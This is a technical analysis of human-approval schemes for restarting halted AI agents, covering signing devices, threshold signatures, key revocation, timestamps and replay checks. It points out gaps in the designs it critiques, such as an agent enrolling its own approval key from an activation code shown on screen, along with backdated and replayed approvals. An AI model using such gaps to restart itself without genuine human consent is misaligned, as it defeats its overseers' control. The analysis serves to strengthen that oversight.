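Authenticator apps that generate six-digit codes meet none of the requirements. The code doesn't refer to any particular decision, and the secret used to generate it usually appears as a QR code during set-up, where the agent may see it. Push-approval apps such as Duo Mobile come much closer. Breckenridge and colleagues assume in Duo's favour that the app signs what it displays and that a biometric check guards the key. Duo still fails because the agent could use the activation code on the platform's screen to enrol its own key,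 and the service receives no attestation that would expose this. If the company trusted Duo to check these things for it, the Android version could count as strong, but the company would have only Duo's word that Alice agreed.

World's app certifies that its user is a unique human, but that certification does not prove what the user approved. By default, the user confirms with a tap on the screen, which software can imitate.

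The ratings come partly from documentation, since Duo's and World's apps are closed source. The "strong" rating also covers different degrees of trust. Countersign depends on the phone's operating system to protect its screen, while a Ledger wallet has no general-purpose operating system on which the agent could install an app. The separate device is safer for a high-value agent, but a phone that Alice already carries and will answer is probably better for the invoice agent, provided the agent can't access it.

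### The Yubico, IBM and Auth0 announcement

In March 2026, Yubico, which makes security keys, announced an approval scheme with IBM and the identity company Auth0. IT Brief New Zealand reported that IBM's agents manage the work, Auth0 handles the approval request, and the approver uses a YubiKey before the action proceeds. The companies' post, by Kaul of IBM Consulting and co-authors from Yubico, gives the example request "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".

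They say that tapping the key ensures that the approver is physically present, that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorisation, and that the approval belongs to a specific verified identity. A tap is good evidence that someone touched the key, but it identifies Alice only if the company enrolled the key properly and she hasn't lent it to anyone. Requiring a PIN as well would strengthen the evidence that it was her.

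The post also claims "clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action". That requires the signature to cover the $500,000 and the vendor, and the post doesn't say that it does. If the tap only logs Alice in to Auth0, she is linked to the transfer by Auth0's records rather than by her signature. The scheme may still be better than a bare security key, because Auth0 sends the details to the approver separately from the agent's interface. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* lists push notifications, SMS and email as ways to ask for consent, but email is the wrong choice if the invoice agent reads Alice's inbox to collect invoices.

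### Rotating and replacing keys

HARP recommends replacing keys once a year and requires it after a suspected leak or the loss of a device. The owner generates a new key pair, and the company registers the new public key and marks the old one as deprecated. Both keys may work during a transition period, after which the company revokes the old one.

A transition period suits a planned key change. Alice can sign the new key's fingerprint with the old key to show continuity, and another principal can confirm it. After a theft, however, a transition period would leave the thief with a working key. HARP's separate section on revocation requires it to take effect immediately when a device is lost or stolen, and the company should follow that rule.

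If Alice no longer has her phone, she can't use her old key to approve a new one. She has to prove her identity again as carefully as she did at enrolment, because anyone can ring the help desk and claim to be Alice with a new phone. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that many push-approval apps fall back on SMS or a backup when a user loses access. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so a weak recovery procedure defeats the purpose of careful enrolment. Countersign doesn't yet have a recovery procedure.

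HARP allows encrypted backups of private keys, but backing up a key used to sign decisions is rarely worth the risk. A backup gives Alice a copy that she could pass to the agent. It is also less necessary than backing up an encryption key, whose loss may make data unrecoverable. If Alice loses her signing key, she can't make new signatures with it, but the old ones still verify against the public key and the company can enrol a new key. If she needs a spare, she can enrol a second device with its own key.

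### Requiring signatures from several principals

Threshold approval, the k-of-n rule mentioned earlier, prevents one stolen key from being enough to restart the agent. Fernandez writes a record with several signatures as

APB⁽ᵏ⁾ = (Eₛ, Dₕ, Σ, k)

where Eₛ and Dₕ are the evidence and decision blocks as before, and Σ is a list of principals with their signatures. The record is valid if at least k different principals on the list are registered, were active at the time, and have valid signatures over the same two blocks. The verifier must also not have accepted the event identifier before. The definition omits the freshness check that a single-signature record has to pass, so the company should add its own time limit.

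The principals can sign at different times on different devices, but the decision block has room for only one name. If Alice writes the decision, Bob signs a line that names Alice as the principal, and his own name appears only in the list outside the signed line. His signature still verifies only with his key, but a field naming every intended signer would make the record clearer.

Fernandez argues that an attacker who holds j keys, where j is less than k, cannot capture the decision, meaning take it over. The attacker can make at most j valid signatures, and reaching k would require forging Ed25519 signatures, which nobody knows how to do.

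The company needs approvals from separate people, not just separate keys. If the registry held the same public key under Alice's and Bob's names, one signature would count for both, because they sign identical bytes. Alice's phone and tablet have different keys but must count as one principal. HARP, which leaves approval by several people to a future version, gives each key its own identifier, so a careless extension could count Alice twice. The registry should reject duplicate keys, and the verifier should count people rather than keys.

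Fernandez adds that the attacker's cost grows linearly with k. This holds only if stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal the next. If one administrator can reset all three phones, an attacker may need to compromise only that administrator.

He also recommends k = ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 for a majority, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With three principals this gives 2 + 1 = 3, so all three would have to sign. Rounding down gives the correct majority, 1 + 1 = 2. The two formulas agree when n is even, but his requires one signature too many when n is odd.

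### Two of three, with a stolen or lost key

Suppose the company requires signatures from any two of Alice, Bob and Carol, and a thief obtains Alice's key. The thief could persuade Bob to sign a decision that appears to come from Alice, without having to steal a second key. Bob should check the case himself instead of relying on her signature.

Suppose each of three keys has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. If any one key can restart the agent, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If two are needed, it is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

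Now suppose that Alice drops her phone in a river. Nobody else has her key, but until she enrols a new one, Bob and Carol must both sign. If each is reachable 90% of the time, as assumed earlier, the chance of failing to get two signatures rises from 2.8% to 19%. Bob and Carol can approve Alice's new key together.

If Bob then loses his phone too, Carol alone cannot approve a restart or a replacement key. The company has to repeat the first enrolment in person, under a procedure it should have written beforehand. When k of n principals must sign, n − k + 1 missing or unwilling principals can block every decision, which is two people if the rule is two of three.

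### Experiment E

Fernandez tested his verifier with Alice, Bob and Carol in seven scenarios, each with 1,000 fresh events.

| Signatures required | Signatures submitted | Result for all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Accepted |
| 2 | Alice and Bob | Accepted |
| 3 | Alice, Bob and Carol | Accepted |
| 2 | Alice | Rejected: too few signatures |
| 3 | Alice and Bob | Rejected: too few signatures |
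| 2 | Alice, with a forged signature for Bob | Rejected: invalid signature |
| 2 | Alice twice | Rejected: duplicate signer |

All 7,000 results were as expected. In 2,000 of them, someone with only Alice's key tried to pass as two signers, by forging Bob's signature or using Alice's twice, and the verifier rejected every attempt. This is reasonable evidence that the code counts correctly, but we can infer little from it about how hard it would be to capture a real company's decisions, because the experiment assumed that the attacker had exactly one key.

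None of the scenarios is labelled "two of three", although many small companies would choose that arrangement. Fernandez describes the case with Alice and Bob as two of two. A useful further test would submit valid signatures from Alice and Carol and a forged one for Bob. The verifier should accept this record under his definition, because it contains two valid signatures. If the code instead rejects the whole record at the first bad signature, anyone who can add a line to the record can block a restart.

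### Separate signatures or one combined signature

Fernandez's record contains a separate signature from each principal. Threshold signature schemes, which he cites as related work, can produce a single signature instead. The principals hold shares of one private key, and any k of them can jointly compute a signature without assembling the whole key. The verifier needs only one public key and checks the result like an ordinary signature.

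Threshold signatures make records smaller and can hide the company's internal arrangements from outsiders. Hiding them is a drawback for a halted agent because, in a typical scheme, a signature made by Alice and Bob looks the same as one made by Bob and Carol, so an auditor cannot tell who approved the restart. Only variants that also reveal which principals took part are bound to a person's identity, although Fernandez classes threshold signatures in general this way.

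Separate signatures take up 64 bytes each, a trivial amount for an agent that halts a few times a week. They also let the company replace Alice's key without involving Bob's or Carol's. A combined signature makes sense when the verifying system can accept only one signature, as with some payment systems. The company should then also have each principal sign the decision separately, and keep those signatures with the record.

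## Revoking a principal

To revoke Alice, the company marks her key as inactive in the registry, and the verifier stops accepting new decisions signed with it. Handling the decisions she has already signed is harder, because it depends on why the company is revoking her.

### Leavers, lost phones and stolen keys

If Alice leaves for another job, her earlier decisions can still be trusted, and the agents she restarted can keep running. If she loses her phone, the decisions she signed before losing it can also be trusted. Any signed with her key afterwards need checking, although a thief would still have to get past the PIN or fingerprint check. The worst case is a thief who has been able to use her key since some unknown date, because any decision signed with it could be a forgery.

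| What happened | Decisions already carried out | Decisions signed but not yet carried out | Agents she restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves | Stand | Reject | Keep running |
| Alice loses her phone | Stand if she still had the phone; check the rest with her | Reject | Halt those restarted since she last had the phone |
| A thief has had her key since an unknown date | Check all that the company cannot date to before the theft | Reject | Halt those whose restart is in doubt |

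The verifier rejects a revoked principal's pending decisions whatever the reason for the revocation, so it can apply one rule to every case. This can mean rejecting a legitimate "resume" that Alice signed two minutes before her last day ended, but then Bob only has to sign a new one.

A stolen key can also do damage that outlasts its revocation. If the thief signed a "recalibrate", the company has to restore the old baseline. If the thief used Alice's key to enrol a new principal, that principal's decisions are suspect too, and so are those of anyone the new principal enrolled.

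OpenPGP, a standard for signed and encrypted email, has "soft" and "hard" revocations (Gillmor, 2023, *Revocation in OpenPGP*). A soft revocation is for a key its owner has retired and leaves earlier signatures valid, while a hard revocation is for a compromised key and invalidates all its signatures. Issuing a hard revocation after every theft would be safe, but if a phone were stolen in October, the company would lose its proof of who restarted an agent in March.

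### The gap between the halt and the signature

Fernandez's rule resembles a soft revocation. The registry stores the time the company revoked a principal. Records signed before that time still verify, with a flag that the principal was later revoked, and the verifier rejects records signed after that time. This suits a principal who leaves the company, and it is more complete than HARP's key-management draft, which rejects all incoming decisions from a revoked key but has no rule for past ones.

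However, Fernandez's verifier departs from the rule he describes by checking whether the principal was active at *t*ₑ, the time in the evidence block. He describes this check as "not revoked before signing", but *t*ₑ is the time of the halt, and the record contains no other time.

Suppose the invoice agent halts at 10:00, the company revokes Alice's authority at 10:01, and she signs "resume" at 10:03. Her signature is genuine and she is in the registry. She was active at 10:00, the evidence is three minutes old, and nobody has used the event identifier. All five checks pass, so the agent restarts even though Alice no longer had authority when she signed.

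The freshness window limits this gap to 300 seconds. But if a company lengthens the window to four hours to give principals time to investigate, a revoked principal could restart agents for up to four hours after being revoked. With several signers there is no limit, because Fernandez's k-of-n rule omits the freshness check. Alice could supply one of two signatures in December for a halt in September, even if the company had revoked her in October.

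None of the experiments he reports revokes anyone. A test of the 10:03 case would need only a few lines of code.

### Backdating in an audit

Records that are months old fail the freshness check, so an auditor has to skip the check or set the verifier's clock back. Either way, the check no longer stops someone with a stolen key from creating records for any date before the revocation.

Suppose an administrator restarted the invoice agent on 12 October without permission, and the company revoked Alice's key on 19 October after she lost her phone. In December the administrator gets the phone and its PIN. He writes an evidence block dated 12 October with a new event identifier, adds a "resume" in Alice's name, and signs both. The record passes verification, with a flag for her later revocation. Her genuine decision of 6 October gives the same result, so the auditor cannot use the flag to tell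 the two records apart.

The company's log might expose the forgery, because a record dated 12 October should not appear among December's entries. But an administrator who can rewrite the log can insert the record among October's entries.

A signing time in the decision block would help with honest mistakes, since an auditor could see that Alice signed at 10:03. It would not stop the administrator, who can enter any time he likes before signing. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft format for signed approvals, states that an offline verifier cannot tell a signature made before a theft from one the thief backdated. If the auditor needs to know whether the signature came before the theft and has no independent evidence, the draft requires the result to be "indeterminate".

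Schrock's own format has a gap like Fernandez's. The offline check tests whether the approver's key was valid when the system issued the request, not when the approver signed. In the draft's example, the system issues the request at 17:21:05 and the approver signs at 17:24:40, so a key revoked at 17:22 would still pass. The signature also doesn't cover the signing time, which is stored beside it. Schrock does tell companies that need current revocation status to check it online before the action.

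### Checking status at the restart

To fix the 10:03 case, the verifier should check Alice's status just before lifting the halt. Website certificates already work this way. The standard procedure in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008; usually known as RFC 5280) requires that a certificate is not revoked at the current time, and support for checking a past date is optional. For a decision with several signatures, the verifier should check every signer again when the last signature arrives.

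Even this check can go wrong if the restart is a separate step. The company might revoke Alice just after the verifier finds her active, and the agent could still start. To prevent this, the system has to put revocations and restarts in a single order, for example by handling both as transactions in one database.

*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that, for one class of agent actions, the effect of a revocation depends on whether it came before the action. If the revocation came first, the system refuses the action. If the action came first, the system records the revocation as late and blocks future use without changing the history of what the agent did. If the system cannot tell which came first, it must refuse the action or report an indeterminate result, and must not guess from clock times.

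If a revocation comes late, the company should also decide whether to halt the invoice agent again. After a theft, it should halt the agent before investigating, because an unnecessary stop does little harm.

### Independent timestamps

Checking status at the restart does not help the auditor in December, who needs evidence that Alice's signature existed before she lost control of her key. A time-stamping authority can provide it. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, known as RFC 3161, set out the procedure:

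1. The verifier hashes the whole signed record, including Alice's signature, and sends the hash to the authority.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result with a key it uses only for timestamps.
3. The verifier checks that the reply contains the right hash and a valid signature, and stores it with the record.

The authority sees only the hash, so it learns nothing about the invoices, and the reply does not identify the company. The administrator can still forge a record in December, but he cannot get an October timestamp for it unless he also controls the authority's key or clock.

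A timestamp may also state its accuracy. Suppose the company revokes Alice at 10:01:00 and her decision is timestamped 10:00:58. If the timestamp is accurate to one second, the authority made it by 10:00:59 at the latest, so the signature came before the revocation. If it is accurate only to five seconds, the authority may have made it as late as 10:01:03, and the order is uncertain. Two timestamps have a definite order only if they are further apart than the sum of their accuracies, unless the authority guarantees that its timestamps are always in order.

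The verifier should get the timestamp, which normally takes moments, before it restarts the agent. If the timestamp authority is unavailable, the verifier can use a second one. If the agent is restarted without a timestamp, the company may be unable to date the record later, and will probably discover this only when it needs the record.

### The date of the theft and the date of the revocation

Pinkas's *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* gives two conditions for proving that someone signed while their certificate was valid: the timestamp must come before the certificate expires and before it is revoked. These conditions aren't enough after a theft. Suppose Alice last had her phone at 18:00 on Friday 16 October and reports the loss at 09:00 on Monday. A "resume" timestamped on Saturday meets both conditions, although the thief may have signed it.

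RFC 5280 therefore has a separate field for the invalidity date. The standard, as quoted in Devart's developer documentation, defines this as the date on which the key is known or suspected to have been compromised. It may be earlier than the revocation date, when the certificate's issuer processed the revocation. A sample entry in Red Hat's *CRL Extensions* has a revocation date of 29 July 2009 and an invalidity date of 24 July.

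With both dates in the registry, an auditor can sort Alice's decisions into these groups:

- Decisions with a timestamp from before 18:00 on Friday stand.
- Decisions that the verifier accepted between then and 09:00 on Monday need checking with Alice.
- Decisions that arrived later should have failed, so an acceptance points to a fault in the verifier.
- Records dated before Friday evening but without a timestamp are indeterminate unless other independent evidence dates them.

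Fernandez's registry records only one date for each revocation. If the company enters Monday, the thief's weekend decisions stay valid. If it enters Friday, the auditor may conclude that the verifier failed to apply a revocation all weekend, when nobody had yet reported the loss.

The company often has to guess when a key was stolen. It should use the last time it can show that Alice alone controlled the key, which may be the day she enrolled it. An earlier date means more decisions to review, but a date after the theft lets forgeries through.

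Software also has to read the two dates correctly. A message on a CA/Browser Forum (2021) mailing list reported that Windows misread revocation dates because one certificate issuer used the invalidity field while another put the effective date in the ordinary revocation field. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* tells issuers to backdate the ordinary field when a key was compromised earlier. It acknowledges that this departs from RFC 5280's recommended practice, but allows it because some software treats that field as the date of compromise. A company that writes its own verifier can avoid this problem by defining both fields and testing a decision that falls between the two dates.

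### Numbered registry versions

The company can establish the order of events without relying on clocks by publishing the registry as a series of signed, numbered versions, each containing a hash of the one before. The verifier can then store, with each decision it accepts, the number of the version it used. If version 41 lists Alice as active and version 42 revokes her, an auditor who has the old versions knows that decisions accepted under version 41 came before the revocation, even if a server's clock was wrong.

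The verifier has to add the number itself, since a thief could write "41" in a forged decision. The timestamp should also cover the number, or an administrator could add it later. The verifier must refuse any version older than the newest it has seen. Otherwise, an attacker could make Alice active again by supplying an old copy.

In Schrock's receipt draft, the registry is a signed directory in which each key has a start and end date. Replacing a key adds a new entry and ends the old one, so the history stays available. The organisation should sign each version with a key that the provider of the approval service does not hold. Otherwise the provider could enrol its own key under Alice's name.

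### Getting the revocation to every verifier

If the company has one verifier and one registry, a revocation takes effect as soon as the registry changes. If it has verifiers in several offices or cloud regions, each may keep its own copy of the registry. A verifier that refreshes its copy every hour will accept a revoked principal for up to an hour, and for half an hour on average.

*Revoke and Let Live* (2012), a design for managing keys on devices, compares two ways to end this exposure. If keys expire, the system becomes secure again once enough time has passed after a theft, whereas revocation messages make it secure as soon as the devices receive them. The company can combine the two by sending revocations immediately and giving each registry entry a one-day lease, like the agent leases described earlier. A verifier that misses the message then accepts Alice for at most a day, but if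 the renewal service fails for a day, nobody can sign.

OpenID's Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing security events between systems, could carry the messages. It supports a set of events called CAEP, which covers ended sessions and changed credentials, so the company's login system could alert every verifier when it disables Alice's account. The company would have to build this connection, because neither Fernandez's design nor HARP's key-management draft provides for it. The company would also have to check its own records for the agents Alice has restarted, because a notice about her account doesn't list them. Schrock describes CAEP events as their issuer's assertion that something happened, so each verifier has to decide which issuers it trusts.

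Verifiers should apply the same care to any revocation, because a false one could lock out an honest principal. Under Schrock's revocation draft, a verifier accepts a revocation only if its signature matches a key that the verifier already trusts for this purpose, since anyone can generate a key and sign a claim that Alice is revoked. RFC 5280 requires the issuer of a revocation list to have a certificate that permits signing such lists. *Clarification to Processing Key Usage Values During Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Validation* (Bonnell, Ito and Okubo, 2026) made a needed update to the RFC's checking procedure in June 2026, 18 years after the RFC was published.

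The revocation draft also lets the company withdraw a single approval. If Alice signs "resume" and then notices a mistake, someone with the authority to revoke that approval can do so while she remains a principal. The revocation identifies both the approval and the action it covers, so nobody can use it against a different approval. Revocations never expire, but one may exist even if a verifier has not received it.

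A buyer of HARP software should ask whether it enforces revocation, because HARP's documents differ on which products must. The key-management draft requires enforcement for compliance, and even products at the lowest conformance level have to implement that draft. But HARP Protocol's *HARP-COMPLIANCE Specification* lists revocation enforcement only among the additions at the highest level.

### When the registry is unreachable

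If a verifier cannot get a current registry, it can fail open, by trusting its old copy, or fail closed, by refusing every restart. The earlier figures for the invoice agent, €500 for a day's stoppage and €50,000 for a day of faulty payments, seem to favour failing open. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the company has revoked Alice since the last copy, accepting her decision costs an average of €5 a day, even assuming a revoked key always leads to faulty payments, while refusing it costs €500 a day.

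That calculation assumes that the outage is unrelated to the theft. A thief who knows that the company has revoked Alice's key has a reason to cut the verifier off from the registry, so during an attack the probability that her key has been revoked may be close to 1. The verifier cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary network fault.

A reasonable compromise is to accept a signed copy for a short fixed time, such as 15 minutes, and then refuse restarts. This keeps restarts available during most brief faults and limits what a thief gains by causing one. Schrock's revocation draft also requires that nobody treat missing or stale status information as proof that a key is still good. Stop orders should keep working throughout, since they need no signature.

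An auditor working offline can confirm from the records that a decision was valid when the verifier accepted it, but not that Alice is still authorised to sign. Schrock forbids software from describing such a record as "currently valid".

### Changing the registry

Fernandez lets only a signed "recalibrate" change the registry, and his principals can sign only in response to a halt. This makes revocation awkward. If Alice loses her phone while every agent is working normally, the company would have to create an artificial halt before anyone could sign the revocation. It would be better to define a separate signed order for registry changes.

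Suspending a key should also be faster than revoking it. If Alice rings at midnight to report her phone stolen, the person on duty should be able to suspend her key at once, without waiting for Bob and Carol to sign. Revoking the key permanently, lifting the suspension or enrolling a new key can wait for the normal signatures. A false suspension, like a false stop order, mostly causes delay.

Suspensions must not lower the number of signatures required. Suppose the rule is a majority of active principals and a thief has Alice's key. The thief suspends Bob and Carol, which leaves Alice as the only active principal, and then restarts the agent with her signature alone. If the rule is always two signatures, the thief can't restart the agent even after suspending Bob and Carol.

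### When the principals cannot agree

If one signature is enough to change the registry, a thief with Alice's key can revoke Bob and Carol. Bob could also revoke Alice first, so the outcome depends on who acts faster rather than who is honest.

Requiring more signatures prevents this, but requiring too many gives a thief a veto. Suppose *f* of the *n* principals may be compromised or refuse to cooperate. They must not be able to change the registry alone, so the number of signatures required, *k*, has to be at least *f* + 1. The others must be able to remove them, so *k* can be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if

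*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

The company therefore needs at least three principals and must require two signatures to withstand one bad principal. To withstand two, it needs five principals and three signatures. Fernandez's majority formula requires three signatures when there are three principals, so nobody could revoke Alice without her own key.

If the company revokes its last active principal, nobody remains to enrol a successor. When the departure is planned, the company should enrol the successor first, and the registry should reject a routine change that would leave too few principals. If the last principal's key is stolen, the company should revoke it even if nobody can then sign, because the agent would only stay stopped, while an active key would let the thief restart it.

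### Recovery keys and outside authorities

If too few principals remain to repair the registry under the ordinary rules, the authority to do so has to come from elsewhere. The company can create a recovery key when it sets up the system and keep it offline, for instance in a bank's safe-deposit box. The key should be able to change the registry but not restart an agent, so that someone who steals it must take another step to restart one, which the principals may notice.

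A recovery key is quick to use and does not depend on anyone outside the company. But a key left unused for years may be missing or unreadable when the company needs it, so someone should test it every year. The verifier can also notify all the principals and wait a day before applying the change, so that they can object. An objection should lead to an in-person meeting rather than automatically cancel the change, because it may have come from the thief.

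Alternatively, an outside authority such as the company's accountant or identity provider can confirm who the new principals are. The authority can check passports and speak to the directors even if the company has lost every key. But a dishonest or deceived authority can enrol an impostor. Schrock's receipt draft warns that the opportunity for forgery moves to whoever controls enrolment. When an outside provider runs the directory, the draft requires a second signature on every new entry, from an administrator in the organisation or from enough existing approvers.

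| | Recovery key | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if someone can reach the safe | Probably days |
| If every principal has lost their key | Works | Works |
| Main danger | Theft or loss of the key | Deception or dishonesty |
| Evidence of who the new principals are | None by itself | An identity check |

For the invoice agent, it is probably best to require both that the accountant confirm the new principals' identities and that two directors fetch the recovery key. An impostor would then have to deceive the accountant and get into the safe. A day or two of delay is tolerable for this agent.

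The company could also appoint someone who can revoke keys but not enrol them. This person could remove Alice's stolen key at once and, if dishonest, could do no worse than keep the agent stopped. *Revocation in OpenPGP* (Gillmor and Gallagher, 2025), a later version of the email draft that has since expired, proposes a new way to delegate revocation. In the earlier version, Gillmor also asks what happens if the revoker's own key is revoked or unusable. Adding another key to revoke that one raises the same problem for the new key. At some point the company has to rely on people who can identify one another in person, as it did when it made the first registry.

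The recovery should continue the numbered series of registry versions. If the verifier accepted a fresh registry with no link to the old one, an attacker could install their own by claiming a deadlock had occurred. The invoice agent stays halted during the recovery, and the new principals then decide its case on newly prepared evidence.

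## Using a decision once, for the halt it was given for

Anyone who handles Alice's signed "resume" file can keep a copy, and the signature on the copy is as valid as the one on the original. The verifier therefore has to make sure that her decision takes effect only once, only while it is still current, and only for the halt she reviewed.

### Freshness and uniqueness

Two of the five checks in Fernandez's verifier deal with reuse. The freshness check applies the 300-second window, and the uniqueness check looks up the event identifier in the verifier's store of accepted identifiers.

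Each check covers a case that the other misses. Suppose Alice signs "resume" at 10:02, the agent restarts, and it halts again at 10:03. If someone resubmits her record at 10:05, it passes the freshness check because it is only three minutes old, but the uniqueness check rejects it because its event identifier has already been used. Suppose instead that her message gets stuck in a queue at 10:02, and at noon Bob discovers that one of the suppliers is a fraud. If the queue delivers the message at 14:00, it passes the uniqueness check because nobody has used its event identifier, but the freshness check rejects it because it is almost four hours old.

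### The fault tests

Fernandez tested both checks by introducing faults. For the freshness check, he shifted the time in the evidence by 13 amounts, from ten minutes before the verifier's clock to ten minutes after it, and submitted 1,000 records at each setting. The verifier accepted every record at 299 seconds and refused every record at 301, in both directions.

The window therefore extends into the future as well as the past, which matters when two machines' clocks differ. Alice has one minute to decide if the clock on the machine that writes the evidence is four minutes slow, and nine if it is four minutes fast. The verifier can avoid this by recording the time on its own clock when it is notified of the halt, and counting from then.

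For the uniqueness check, he submitted one signed record 1,000 times. Without the store of used identifiers, the verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions, 999 of them wrongly. With the store, it accepted only the first. This shows that a time limit alone does not stop reuse.

Fernandez also had 16 threads (parts of one program that run side by side) submit 50 records each, and the verifier accepted each of the 800 exactly once. He credits a lock that lets only one thread use the store at a time, so that two threads cannot both accept the same identifier. But every record in this test had a different identifier, so no two threads submitted the same one. A better test would submit the same record from all 16 threads at once and count the acceptances. Even if the lock works, it protects only one program, so a company that runs the verifier on two servers needs a shared database instead.

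Fernandez concludes that the order of the checks never lets a fault get past one of them. His tests introduced one fault at a time, so they do not support this claim for combinations of faults. For example, if a verifier restarts with an empty store and its clock has jumped back an hour, a record that Alice signed and the company used an hour ago will pass both checks. The paper names the test script but does not say where to download it, so readers have to judge the verifier by his description.

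### How long Alice has to decide

If Alice takes six minutes, she misses the 300-second limit and the system has to prepare a new evidence block. The system generates the event identifier when it builds a block, so a second block for the same halt has a different identifier. Suppose the system prepares a second block at 10:04 because Alice has not answered, and sends it to Bob. At 10:04:30 Alice signs "resume" on the first block, and twenty seconds later Bob signs "deny" on the second. Both blocks are fresh and neither identifier has been used, so the verifier accepts two contradictory orders for one halt. To prevent this, the company should give each halt a number that stays the same, and keep only one evidence block current per halt by cancelling the old block whenever the system prepares a new one.

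The company could also allow more time. Once the verifier reliably records which decisions it has used, the time limit only has to ensure that the decision is based on current facts. These facts change slowly while the agent is stopped. A supplier may complain or the bank may return a payment, but the agent adds nothing to its own history. AgentField's approval feature gives approvers 72 hours by default, and the examples in its documentation, *Human-in-the-loop*, use limits between 4 and 48 hours. Four hours would probably suit the invoice agent. The evidence should state the expiry time, so that Alice knows her deadline and her signature covers that time.

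What happens at the deadline matters more than its length. In AgentField's documentation, a table shows the agent running again with the result "expired", but according to another passage the system cancels the run. One of the code examples treats the lack of a reply as approval. That might be acceptable for a draft blog post, but when a decision about a persistent halt expires, the agent has to stay stopped.

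### Remembering used decisions

Fernandez defines uniqueness within "the current verification session", leaves the calling program to supply the store, and does not require the store to survive a restart. Suppose the verifier accepts Alice's "resume" at 10:02, restarts at 10:03 with an empty store, and the agent halts again half a minute later. Until 10:05, anyone with a copy of her record can use it to lift the new halt. The duplicate test also shows that the verifier does not check uniqueness if the program supplies no store, so the verifier should not run without one.

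Saving the store to disk solves most of this, but the company has to keep the identifiers long enough. The window runs in both directions, so a record accepted 300 seconds before its stated time stays fresh for 600 seconds, and the store must keep each identifier for at least that long. HARP Protocol requires its equivalent store to keep entries until the decision expires, plus an allowance for clock differences, and recommends a minimum of ten minutes. It is simpler never to delete identifiers. Each takes up 16 bytes, so the identifiers for all 1,800 decisions in Fernandez's simulation would fit in 29 kilobytes.

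Records with several signatures have no freshness check, so deleting their identifiers from the store is safe only if the company has added its own time limit. Otherwise, a two-signature "resume" from March would work again once its identifier was deleted.

Keeping a list of open halts is safer than keeping a list of used identifiers. With a list of open halts, the verifier accepts a decision only if the decision's event identifier belongs to an open halt, and it closes that halt on acceptance. If the verifier loses this list, it will accept no decisions and the agent stays stopped, whereas a verifier that loses its list of used identifiers will accept every recent decision again.

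### Naming the agent and the verifier

With a list of open halts, the verifier can also compare the record with the halt awaiting a decision. But the evidence does not identify the agent or the verifier that should receive the record.

Suppose the company also runs a test copy of the invoice agent, which pays imaginary suppliers, and both use the same registry. When both halt, Alice signs "resume" for the test copy without much thought. If her record reaches the real agent's verifier within five minutes, it passes all five checks, because her key is registered, the record is fresh, and the identifier is new to this verifier.

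*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft format for authorising a planned series of agent actions, includes both names in the signed data, with one field for the agent and another for the gate that may accept the authorisation. The gate must refuse the authorisation if either field differs from the expected value. Adding the same two fields to the evidence block would prevent Alice's decision about the test copy from being applied to the real agent.

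If a record has several signatures, the verifier should run the uniqueness check once for the whole record. If it checked each signature separately, Alice's would use up the identifier and Bob's would then fail. Fernandez's records with two and three signatures passed his tests, so his code presumably avoids this. A record with too few signatures should not use up the identifier, or anyone who submitted Alice's signature early could stop Bob from adding his.

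### A sequence for the verifier

The following pseudocode puts these checks in order. It assumes the evidence contains the additions suggested above and a hash of the agent's saved state.

```
receive(record):
    evidence, decision = parse(record.signed_bytes)

    begin transaction
        halt = find and lock halt number evidence.halt_number
        if there is none, or halt.status is not "waiting":  reject
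        if evidence differs from halt.current_evidence:     reject
        if too few different principals, all active now,
           have validly signed record.signed_bytes:         reject
        if now is later than evidence.expires_at:           reject
        if hash(halt.saved_state) is not
           evidence.state_hash:                             reject

        save record
        if decision is "resume":  halt.status = "resuming"
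        otherwise:                halt.status = "stopped"
    commit

    if decision is "resume":
        start agent from halt.saved_state within decision.scope
        halt.status = "closed"
```

The verifier rejects a record by abandoning the transaction and leaving the agent stopped. A "deny" or a "recalibrate" also uses up the current evidence, so a later "resume" needs a new block.

A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. The lock makes any other transaction on the same halt wait until the current one finishes. If two copies of Alice's decision arrive together, the verifier processes the second only after it has finished with the first, and by then the halt is no longer "waiting". If the verifier instead checked and changed the status in two separate operations, both copies could pass the check before the status changed.

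Another paper in Fernandez's series, *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), expresses this idea as a function,

F: S × A → D × S,

which takes the current state and a requested action and returns a decision together with the new state. When several agents make requests at the same time, the system passes them to F one by one. For Alice's record, the first call returns "allow" and a state in which the halt is no longer waiting. The second call starts from that new state and returns "deny". The APB verifier does not follow this pattern, because it returns only a verdict and relies on the calling program for the store.

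The halt, its status and the saved decision must all be in the same database. Schrock's draft has a similar requirement, and rules out updating separate databases one after another and making corrections if an update fails. A crash partway through could leave the decision marked as used in one database and unused in another.

### A crash before the restart

The agent starts only after the transaction, so the machine can crash between the two. If it crashes before the commit, the database discards the changes and Alice's record can be submitted again. If it crashes afterwards, the halt's status is "resuming" and her decision has already been used. This status alone does not show whether the agent never started or started and made three payments before the crash.

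Restarting the agent could repeat those payments, while leaving it stopped only causes delay. Schrock also favours stopping when there is a similar doubt. The gate uses up the one-time right before the action begins, and if the outcome is unclear, it records the action as "indeterminate", which the draft describes as "not failure and not permission to retry". Someone then has to find out what happened, but the attempt counts as used even if the action never took place. The only software that implements the draft comes from Schrock's own team, so this rule has had little independent testing.

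In HARP Protocol's draft, a request moves from "approved" to "executed", but the draft does not specify whether the software changes the status before or after it acts. If the software acts first and crashes before changing the status, it will find the request still "approved" and may carry it out twice.

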